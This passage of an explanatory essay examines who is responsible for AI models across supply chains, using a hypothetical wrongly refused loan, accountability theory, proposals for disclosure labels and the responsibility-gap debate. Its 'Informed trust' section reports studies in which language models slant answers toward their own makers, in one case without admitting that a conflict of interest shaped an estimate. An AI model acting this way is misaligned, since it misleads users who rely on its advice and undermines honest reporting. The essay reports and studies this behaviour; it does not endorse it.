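# Telling users who is responsible for an AI model

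## What does it mean to say who is responsible for an AI model?

An artificial intelligence (AI) product usually combines the work of several organisations. One company trains a model, another may adapt it to a particular job, a third may run it in a data centre, and a fourth may sell the result under its own brand. Which of them is responsible depends on what each company did and on what "responsible" means. The word has at least five meanings, and different companies are often responsible under different meanings.

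### Models and products

A model is the component of an AI product that turns inputs into outputs such as text, scores or images. There is little agreement on where the model ends and the rest of the product begins. This boundary matters legally because the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets separate duties for suppliers of models and suppliers of whole systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and regulatory documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, the specification for computing with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, the standing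 instructions a company writes for its chatbot and any database the model consults are part of the system but not the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the application built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model it then ran on, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. The disclosures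 did not change the model, so the data may well have remained in it.

The organisation that trains a model, or substantially retrains it, is its developer. In the first stage of training, the developer produces a base model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters again through further training on narrower data, such as radiological images. Because this needs much less computing, many companies can fine-tune a model that very few could have trained.

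A company can use someone else's model in two main ways. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download its parameters, run them and alter them within the terms of the licence. Otherwise, the company rents access through an application programming interface (API). Its software sends data to another firm's computers, which run the model and send back the result. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. The network of organisations behind such a product is its AI supply chain. Companies nearer the origin of a component are upstream, and those nearer the finished product's user are downstream.

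### A wrongly refused loan

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the meanings of "responsible". Lab A trains a general-purpose language model and releases its weights publicly. Firm B downloads the model and fine-tunes it on old lending records to recommend approving or refusing loan applications. Cloud host C runs B's version on its servers and offers it through an API. Bank D sends its customers' applications to that API and displays the answers in its own app, under its own brand. D is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its customers.

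A freelance translator applies to D for a loan. She earns enough under the bank's published rules, but the app refuses her and shows only D's name. The error began at B, whose lending records contained very few self-employed people, so the fine-tuned model treats a month without income as the loss of a job. Nobody at D caught the error because the bank had decided to send refusals without staff reading them.

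### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning it was his duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning he was mentally competent. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's distinctions. It assumes mental capacity and uses four senses of responsibility: cause, role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

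Cause is the broadest of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. All four companies pass that test. Without A's parameters, B's fine-tuning, C's servers or D's decision to skip human checks, this refusal would not have reached this customer. So the causal answer to the translator's question is "everyone", which is true and of little use to her. (The difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many helped to produce is known as the problem of many hands; where it seems that nobody at all can fairly be held responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

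Responsibility in the sense of a role means having a particular job to do, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The four companies have different responsibilities in this sense. A might reasonably owe its downloaders an honest description of what the model can and cannot do. B's job was to make a model fit for lending and to test it on the kinds of people who apply for loans. C has to keep the service running and secure. The bank has to decide applications properly, whatever software it buys.

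According to Porter and colleagues, a party that helped cause a bad outcome deserves blame only if it could in practice have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. B seems blameworthy because it could have counted the self-employed borrowers in its records before selling a lending model. How much blame D deserves depends on what B told it. If B had warned D that it had few records of self-employed borrowers and D went ahead anyway, much of the blame would shift to D. A and C deserve little blame, because A would have had to foresee one use among thousands and C never looks at the applications.

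A party can legally owe compensation without being to blame. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's negligence although it did nothing wrong itself. In negligence, the most common ground for such claims in English-speaking legal systems, the injured person must show that the other party owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her harm of a kind the duty covered. The translator would probably start with D, the only company she has dealt with. She could not normally rely on a promise that B made to D, because contracts, with few exceptions, create duties only between the parties who signed them. D might use that promise to recover from B what it paid her. Whether a wrongful refusal supports a claim at all depends on the country.

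The remaining duty is to explain the decision. The translator can fairly expect D to tell her why it refused her, but D knows only that the model recommended refusal. B could discover the gap in its records, but has never heard of her. A could explain how it trained the base model, but that wouldn't help her understand why she was refused.

None of these answers is "the model". Porter and colleagues rule it out on the grounds that no legal system treats AI systems as persons and that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. But in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned cause, blame, praise and liability to AI programs and humans to a similar degree, though they assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to the humans. This shows how people talk about responsibility in one setting, not who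 ought to pay. A program cannot compensate anyone, so a customer who blames "the computer" still has to find a party who can.

### Answering to someone

The duty to explain is one part of accountability, a concept that political scientists developed for governments long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

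So accountability has three steps: explanation, then debate and judgement, then consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets them out in the same order and adds that the consequences can be good as well as bad. Scholars have disputed whether the last step is essential. Bovens thinks it is, because the possibility of a penalty, even if none follows, separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it does not exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at securing redress.

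By this standard the translator on her own is a weak forum. She can ask the bank why it turned her down, but the bank can reply with a form letter. Bovens has the same doubt about public agencies' accountability to their clients, who often lack the power to judge and sanction. The translator's position is much stronger if she can turn to an ombudsman or a court. A is not accountable to her at all. Printing A's name in the bank's app would identify A to her, but it would not oblige A to reply. That obligation, along with the forum and the consequences, has to come from somewhere else, usually a law or a contract.

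Cobbe and colleagues distinguish accountability as a mechanism, which is Bovens's sense, from the looser sense of accountability as a virtue, which means being open and responsive and is the more common usage in the United States. A company may have the virtue, or advertise it, even if nobody is in a position to call it to account. Cobbe and colleagues also object to applying the word to software instead of to the organisations responsible for it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the test to AI itself and finds that in too many cases people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Kun's worry is fair, but the approach of Cobbe and colleagues seems more practical for the refused loan, because a regulator can fine a bank but not a model.

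### Three kinds of disclosure

A company can disclose that a system is AI, how the system works, or who is behind it. Public discussion tends to call all three "transparency", although a company can disclose any one without the others.

Lawmakers have given much of their attention to disclosure that something is AI. In *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) studied a draft clause of the EU AI Act requiring that people be told they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. In two workshops, sixteen researchers, designers and engineers raised 149 questions about the draft. One was "Who is going to be responsible for the consequences?", which the clause does not specify. Bank D could comply by displaying "automated assistant" at the top of the screen, without naming A, B or C.

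Disclosing how a system works means publishing documents about its training data, capabilities and limits, or giving reasons for a particular decision. D might publish a page explaining that its assistant weighs income, existing debts and payment history. That would help the translator judge whether the refusal was sound, but the page wouldn't have to mention B. Conversely, the line "model by Lab A, adapted by Firm B" names two companies but doesn't explain her refusal.

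Bovens argues that accountability requires openness but that openness is not enough, because a published document need not come before any particular forum. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, criticises the literature for still treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or legal liability. It adds that organisations routinely use language models without naming an accountable party or defining a route to correction.

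### What a label could contain

An accountability label would state, on a product or in its files, who answers for an AI system and how to reach them. British public bodies already publish something close to one under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Their records cover algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Each record lists the tool's name, a contact email, the organisation and team in charge, the job title of the senior person accountable, and any outside supplier's role. The guidance recommends giving a team's email address rather than an individual's, because individuals leave. An earlier version of the standard also has fields for the supplier's name and its number in the British company register.

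For the loan, a fairly full label might look like this.

| Entry | In the loan example | Use to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Bank D | Identifies who made the decision about her |
| Legal entity | D's registered company name and number | Identifies whom she can sue or report |
| Contact for complaints | D's lending complaints team | Gives her a person to write to |
| Developer of the adapted model | Firm B | Points to where the error arose |
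| Base model and its developer | Lab A's model, by name | Lets her, or an investigator, find known faults |
| Version | Release numbers for A's and B's models, with the date of the decision | Fixes which model refused her |

The registered name matters because a brand may cover several companies, and a court can only act against one that legally exists. The version matters because AI products change after release. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers update parameters and instructions while deployers alter the data a model consults, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one that runs a week later. If the translator complains in June about a refusal in March, B may have replaced the model in between. The case for naming C is weaker, because the translator has nothing to ask of a company that only ran the servers unless the fault was an outage or a leak of her data.

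The base model needs its own entry because a rule about suppliers may not cover it. The British supplier field covers organisations under contract to develop all or part of a tool. If D were a public body that had hired B, B would belong in that field but A would not, because B downloaded A's model and nobody hired A.

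## Why should users be told which company is behind a model?

The demand that people be able to find out who is behind an automated system is older than today's AI products. An influential early version concerned robots.

### Three versions of the demand

In September 2010, two of Britain's public research funders held a retreat on robotics for engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists. The participants drafted five rules, which went online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published in a journal as *Principles of Robotics*. The fifth reads: "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." In the version for general readers, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The drafters thought robots should be treated like cars, for which Britain keeps a register of who is responsible, rather than like dogs and cats,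 whose owners don't have to register. They suggested either a licence and register, perhaps only for robots whose ownership is not obvious, or a searchable online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains the idea with a car that has smashed into a house. Even if the car is empty, the householder can trace its owner through the number plate, and the same should hold for a robot. This works for a physical object with one keeper, but a language model can run in thousands of products at once, so a register of models would not identify who had used one on a particular customer. In the loan example, Bank D, which put the system to use, is the nearest thing to a registered keeper, and the online licence would probably also list Firm B as the manufacturer.

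The philosopher Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, objects that the fifth rule only restates existing law, because people and companies are already liable for what they do. This seems only half right. A company can be legally liable without the injured person knowing which company it is, and the rule's version for general readers is about finding out who is responsible.

A second version came from FAT/ML, a community of researchers working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, asks developers and product managers to provide externally visible ways to seek redress and to create an internal role responsible for fixing problems promptly. It does not ask for a company's name as such. The algorithm's creators should also publish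 an impact statement at launch that says who is responsible if the product harms users and gives contact details. An article by Diakopoulos and Friedler, excerpted on The Living Library, adds that the principle concerns redress and the authority to make changes, not legal responsibility. B could comply in full by publishing a statement on its own website, but the translator has never heard of B and would not think to look there.

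The broadest version comes from the American law professor Frank Pasquale, who first proposed it in *Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017) as an addition to three laws that the legal scholar Jack Balkin had put forward for a society run partly by algorithms. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from Pasquale's 2020 book, says that AI systems "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". The law is directed at the people who build the systems. Pasquale would also require the original creator to build in limits on how a system can change, and to record what influenced it. Someone who hacks or disables those limits would become responsible for what follows.

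In the loan example, Pasquale's law would require at least A, B and D to be named on the screen, and C too if running the servers counts as control. *Humanizing Automation*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, interprets the law as keeping creators and owners liable for failures, but the law's wording requires only disclosure. Squitieri complains in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age* that Pasquale's book says little about who would enforce any of its laws.

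The case for telling users who is behind a model can rest on redress, deterrence, informed trust or public power. These separate arguments support naming different parties.

### Redress

The British drafters relied mainly on this argument. They wanted people harmed by a robot to be able to stop it and to seek compensation. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A person whom an AI system has wrongly harmed should be able to have the error corrected or receive compensation.
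2. To get either, she must bring her complaint to a party that can correct the error or has a duty to pay.
3. She cannot bring a complaint to a party she cannot identify.
4. So she should be able to identify a party that can correct the error or has a duty to pay.

For the refused loan, that party is D, the bank, which made the decision and can reverse it. The app already shows the bank's name, though perhaps not the registered name a court would need. The translator needs B's name only if she has her own claim against B, or if D has gone out of business or denies that it was at fault. She doesn't need A's or C's name for this complaint.

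The argument therefore adds little when a customer is dealing with a well-known bank. It matters much more when people can't tell who is responsible, as with a robot in a stranger's garden or an anonymous chatbot that has persuaded someone to hand over their savings. It doesn't require anyone to display a name in advance, as long as anyone who is harmed can get the name afterwards, quickly and without a lawsuit.

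### Deterrence

The second argument concerns harms that have not happened yet:

1. A company takes more care when it expects its failures to cost it customers, reputation or money.
2. Customers and the public can impose those costs only on a company they can connect with the failure.
3. A supplier whose name never reaches them escapes many of those costs.
4. So the companies whose care would prevent the harm should be named.

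Premise 1 is an empirical claim about how firms behave. If it is true, B is the most useful name to give in the loan case, because B could have prevented the error most easily. D should also be named, because it chose to send refusals that no employee had read.

Naming Lab A is harder to justify on this ground. If Lab A were blamed for every failure of every product built on its model, it would be blamed for many failures it could do little to prevent. Naming it would still make sense if the same fault appeared in many of those products.

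Naming B on the translator's screen would probably not deter B much by itself. She sees only her own refusal and cannot tell that it was an error, or that self-employed people are being refused across the country. Other banks could penalize B by choosing a different supplier, but to do that they need a record of B's failures as well as its name.

### Informed trust

People discount advice according to who gives it. A saver treats a recommendation from a fund's own salesman differently from the same words from an independent adviser. The argument applies this habit to models:

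1. People reasonably adjust their trust in information to the interests and choices of its source.
2. A model's answers partly reflect the interests and choices of the company that trained it.
3. Users usually cannot detect this from the answers themselves.
4. So users should know who trained a model before they rely on it.

The second premise now has a fair amount of evidence. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages and then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. American companies' models, questioned in English, were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Some of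 that gap comes from the language of the question, because the same model gives different assessments in different languages. The maker's name is therefore at best a rough guide to a model's political slant. NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar language effect in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, which matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

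In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested more directly whether models favour the companies that made them. Using hypotheses and methods fixed in advance, they gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comment in 25 different ways. They scored each company's models on a scale where 0 means even treatment and 1 means wholly favourable answers about the model's own maker and wholly unfavourable ones about the other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such effect. The biases were modest, and in all four companies whose models showed one, the newest model was the least biased, although it may also have been better at recognising a test. The experiment cannot show whether any company intended the result.

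*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) supports the third premise, that a user reading one answer has little chance of noticing the bias. It asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, with the user mentioning a possible investment in an AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on this question, and one of Google's models leaned slightly against Google. This does not contradict the small effect that Finke and Casper found for OpenAI, because commenting on bad news and estimating a probability are different tasks. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

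This argument depends on knowing which company's name would warn the user, and that is not entirely clear. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were "Kingo", a fictitious model trained by a fictitious company, and the models came to favour that company. The experiment measured how strongly models associated a company with "good", which is weaker evidence than biased advice would be. Even so, if Bank D's instructions tell A's model that it is the bank's own assistant, it may well come to favour D. Political content seems more persistent. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers building on Chinese base models struggled to remove the official line embedded in them, and warned that Europeans could encounter it in chatbots without knowing where the model came from.

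Almost none of this matters for a refused loan. A's view of Hong Kong politicians does not affect whether the translator gets her money. B made the choices that affected her, so this argument requires naming B, and even that would help her only if she could learn something about B's record. Telling her that the model was trained on data from few self-employed borrowers would help her more than either name. A's name would matter much more if the bank's app also answered general questions about the news or investments.

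### Public power

The fourth argument treats some companies less as sellers than as a kind of government:

1. Those who hold power over people who cannot easily avoid it owe the public an account of how they use it.
2. Companies whose models settle who gets credit, work or housing hold such power.
3. The public cannot call a company to account if it does not know that the company is involved.
4. So those companies should be publicly named.

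Pasquale comes closest to this view. In an interview with Money on the Left (2020), he compares ordinary people to someone on the wrong side of a one-way mirror, because large firms and governments can watch them but they cannot see what is done with their data. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, some members of Congress wanted credit scores to leave out late payments by people near New Orleans. The credit bureaus replied that scoring was an objective science with no room for morals. Pasquale answers that deciding what to count is already a moral decision, and he has come to think that the systems for granting credit should be more public. Squitieri quotes a related line from the book: "Distance frustrates accountability and threatens to obscure responsibility in a haze of computation."

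Which companies in the supply chain must be named depends on scale. If B sells its model to only one bank among many, D holds the power, and the translator can apply elsewhere. Suppose instead that B supplies forty banks. D refuses her, and a second bank with a different brand refuses her for the same reason because it uses the same model. B's treatment of a month without income now works like a national lending policy, and showing only the banks' names hides that. B must then be named to everyone, including people who have never applied for a loan. The same would apply to A if most lending systems were built on its base model and the fault lay in that model. C would need to be named only if it used its control of the servers to decide who could run which models.

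If bank staff read B's recommendations, B could fairly reply that it only recommends and the banks decide, but D's staff don't read them. A bigger weakness in the case for naming B is that a public account would also have to cover the criteria B uses.

### Older naming rules

Lawmakers required names on other products long before AI. EU food labels must carry the name and address of the business under whose name the food is sold. This rule gives buyers a business to seek redress from, but it does not cover the farms and mills behind the product. A separate rule requires food businesses to record who supplied them and which businesses they supplied, and to show those records to the authorities on request, so that inspectors can trace the whole chain. Manufacturers of most other consumer goods sold in the EU must also give a name, a postal address and an electronic address.

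A British statute of 1799 required printers to put their name and address on what they printed, so that the government could trace seditious pamphlets. It worked by deterring critics of those in power. A rule that everyone behind an AI system must identify themselves could be used in the same way, for example against a dissident who releases a modified model. That is a reason to aim such rules at companies that make decisions about other people.

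Disclosure rules for political advertising are mostly meant to help people decide how far to trust what they see. British law requires election material, including much online material, to carry the promoter's name and address, and American federal law requires many political advertisements to state who paid for them. When the US Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for campaign money in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it reasoned that voters could use the information to judge which interests a candidate would be likely to serve. The Court also said that disclosure would deter corruption and help detect breaches of the limits on donations.

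Drones are the closest example of what the British roboticists had in mind, and Bryson cites them as a problem the group foresaw. In the United States, most registered drones must broadcast an identifying number as they fly. Anyone nearby can receive it, but only the aviation authority, and the police through it, can match it to an owner. This helps people seek redress and deters misuse while protecting the owner's privacy. It works badly against people who mean harm, because they are unlikely to register their drones. Police never identified who was responsible after reports of a drone closed London's Gatwick airport shortly before Christmas 2018.

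### Objections

One worry is that nobody reads notices. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), which is about telling people that they are talking to an AI, points out that not all users will know to look for a sign on the screen. This is a serious problem for informed trust, because a name can't change how much a user trusts an answer if she never notices it. For the other arguments, far fewer people have to read the notice. Like a number plate, the name may matter only after something has gone wrong, and one journalist or regulator who notices B's name in forty banking apps could be enough to inform the public.

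A bank might say instead that its own name is enough. It knows its suppliers, has contracts with them and can afford lawyers, so the customer should complain to D and leave D to pursue B. This is largely correct for the translator's own complaint, and she doesn't have to work out whose fault the refusal was. But the bank's argument assumes that D has a reason to pursue B. A wrongly refused loan costs D only a little profit that it never sees, and B's contract may limit what D can recover. D has no contract with A. Naming only D also doesn't address the public power argument when the problem is that forty banks share one supplier.

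Suppliers' names can also be commercially sensitive. A rival could learn whose lending model works well, and an attacker could learn which known weaknesses to try. But naming B reveals nothing about its training data or methods, so the secret is narrower than "trade secret" suggests. Under a compromise based on the food rules, the customer would see D's name and a regulator could obtain the rest. That would allow redress and provide some deterrence, since the regulator could act against B. It would not support informed trust or public power, which depend on people outside the regulator knowing B's name. Whether to publish B's name should probably depend on how many people its model affects.

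The last objection is that a long list can make things worse. Müller doubts that there is ever just one responsible person for a robot, since its user, seller and manufacturer all have responsibilities. He adds that the "person" in the British rule should be a legal person, which can be a company. Some proposals would also identify individual developers. Müller's point implies a list of several names, and Pasquale's plural wording invites one. Given four names, the translator might write to A, which refers her to B, which tells her that the bank made the decision. Boden and colleagues offered a partial answer, accepting that designer and user might share the liability but wanting the register to give an injured person "a place to start". For the loan, that means putting D first, with a duty to take the complaint whoever is at fault. B and A would be listed below it, with a few words on what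 each did.

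## Can anyone be held responsible when many people and a learning system produce the result?

An accountability label is useful only if there is someone to name. Firm B was fairly clearly to blame for the translator's refused loan, because it sold a lending model without checking whether its records covered self-employed people. Blame is harder to assign when so many people contribute to a harm that each can truthfully say their own part was small. It is also harder if a machine learned its behaviour in use, since its makers may say they could not have known what it would do.

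### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), a study of government, named the problem of many hands. When many officials have contributed to a bad decision, people usually blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. Thompson rejects both responses as distortions of what responsibility means. He would ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance of the facts or under compulsion.

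Assigning responsibility is largely a matter of deciding which excuses to accept. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuse works for one person, it also works for the someone else, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. The same reasoning applies to companies. Company B might say that if it had not sold Bank D a flawed lending model, a competitor would have sold D one just as bad, but the competitor could say the same about B.

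Thompson also holds executives responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, people at B can be responsible even if none of them predicted that the model would treat a month without income as the loss of a job, because a competent supplier to lenders knows that old lending records tend to leave some groups out.

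Thompson thinks the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis may still far exceed what the people who made mistakes could reasonably answer for, even when their faults are added together. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that philosophers are too quick to declare such shortfalls in blame "in principle", mostly because of how they look for responsible individuals. Whoever is right, a shortfall in blame doesn't prevent a court from ordering a company to pay for the whole loss.

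Thompson's own remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. An organisation should appoint particular people to monitor and correct its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but the two requirements conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. He admits the irony that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. He also warns against investigations that avoid naming individuals. The 567-page report by the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, which Thompson thinks made it a worse guide for later decision makers.

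### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Machine learning makes this problem of "many hands" worse, because the base model a company starts from is itself the work of many people. If a base model's developer never says clearly what the model is for, the developer may share the blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues still think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

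Another barrier is that programmers have long treated bugs as an inevitable hazard of large systems, for which nobody is at fault. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests. When it misreads a patient's scan, the developer can say the mistake was one of the expected 6%. If its accuracy falls in real use, the developer may call that a bug, even if negligence was the cause. B could similarly say that every lending model refuses some good borrowers. That is true, but it would explain errors scattered among all applicants better than errors concentrated on the self-employed.

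People also blame the computer itself. When software takes over a job that a responsible person used to do, it is natural to blame the software instead. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the death but had no intent.

The last barrier, ownership without liability, comes from contracts. Software companies keep the rights and profits of ownership, while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the product does. Lab A's licence would very probably contain such a disclaimer. It might protect A from a claim by B, but the translator never agreed to it.

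Several of these barriers can appear in a single case. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies Nissenbaum's list to a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had reused software from older models and removed the hardware that would have stopped an overdose. It at first told hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. People were to blame, although investigators took a long time to work out what they had done wrong. In general, Nissenbaum's barriers make responsibility hard to find or easy to avoid, but they do not eliminate it.

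### Matthias's responsibility gap

A more radical claim is that sometimes there is no responsibility to find. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made it in 2004. For Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, the starting point is the way people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The instructions for a product, written or merely understood, tell the user what it will do, and so pass control of it from the maker to the user. Learning machines break this arrangement. With one premise added that Matthias takes for granted, the argument runs:

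1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information that the operator lacks, or runs where no expert is available.
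4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. So there are harms for which it is just to hold nobody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office-tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since it was installed. It may even be possible to prove that waiting times will approach the best achievable average, but that doesn't rule out a long wait on a particular morning. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias regards them as a feature of the design, although a traditional engineer would consider them defects.

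Society could refuse to use such machines, but he thinks most citizens would not accept losing benefits such as automated diagnosis in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Almost twenty years later he told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap still had no accepted solution and was getting wider.

The translator's refusal does not fall into this gap, because B finished training its model before D used it and could have found the error. The case would come closer if B's model kept learning from repayments at D and, after a year, had picked up a rule that nobody wrote against applicants whose income arrives in foreign currencies. Suppose also that B tested the model carefully before selling it, and that D cannot inspect it. The translator has clients abroad, so the app refuses her.

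Many of today's language models fit the argument less well than the lift does, because their parameters stay fixed between releases. Nobody can predict each of their answers, so a version of premise 2 still holds. But a company can test a fixed model for as long as it likes before releasing it, so "we could not have known" is a weaker excuse than it was for the lift.

### Replies to Matthias

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies by whether the writer denies that the gap exists, accepts it without much concern, or accepts it and worries. The step of the argument that each reply disputes matters more for a person seeking redress.

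Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. His main target is premise 1, which makes control the only test for all responsibility. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts. The notes to an interview with him, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, list three: attribution, accountability and answerability. B may not deserve blame for the currency rule, but the translator can still reasonably demand that B explain and remove it. Tigard also questions premise 4, since he thinks the practice can include machines. This argument is less convincing for the loan, because a customer gains nothing from resenting a program.

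Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questions whether the conclusion is alarming and mostly does not dispute the premises. He asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems too quick. If an insurance fund compensated the translator and D gave her the loan, she might not mind much that nobody deserved blame. John Danaher goes further than Königs in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs someone, he thinks, handing the decision to a machine could spare a person the burden of making it.

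In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability exists when the people involved cannot explain to one another what the system did and why, and a gap in public accountability exists when officials cannot explain it to citizens. A gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs, when engineers and managers don't see preventing it as their job. This division also challenges premise 1, because a lack of control and foresight excuses people from blame but not from the other duties. B could close the gap in explanation by keeping records of what its model learns each month, even if nobody is culpable for the currency rule. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to build systems that respond to human reasons, with at least one person who understands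 both the system and their own responsibility for it.

Others accept all four premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because a person can become responsible by agreeing to be. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* uses the term "moral gambit" for accepting responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance, knowing that it may not behave as expected. A bank could likewise promise to answer for every decision its app makes, but the promise alone would not expose it to any penalty. Thompson complains that officials are often allowed to "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, and a company's promise would need a contract or a law to make it binding.

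Perhaps the most damaging reply to Matthias is in one of his own footnotes. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. For the executive on the 34th floor, it is close to the main point. B chose to sell banks a model that would go on changing after the sale, even though it did not choose the currency rule. By Thompson's standard, B's ignorance of that rule is no excuse if B knew that such a model was likely to pick up some bad rule. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, although the law often makes people pay for harms they could not have prevented. His argument shows at most that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a machine's particular act, and someone may still owe the injured person an explanation or compensation.

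### Blame on the wrong party

People rarely conclude that nobody was responsible for a failure. They are more likely to blame somebody who had little to do with it, and giving users a name can make this worse.

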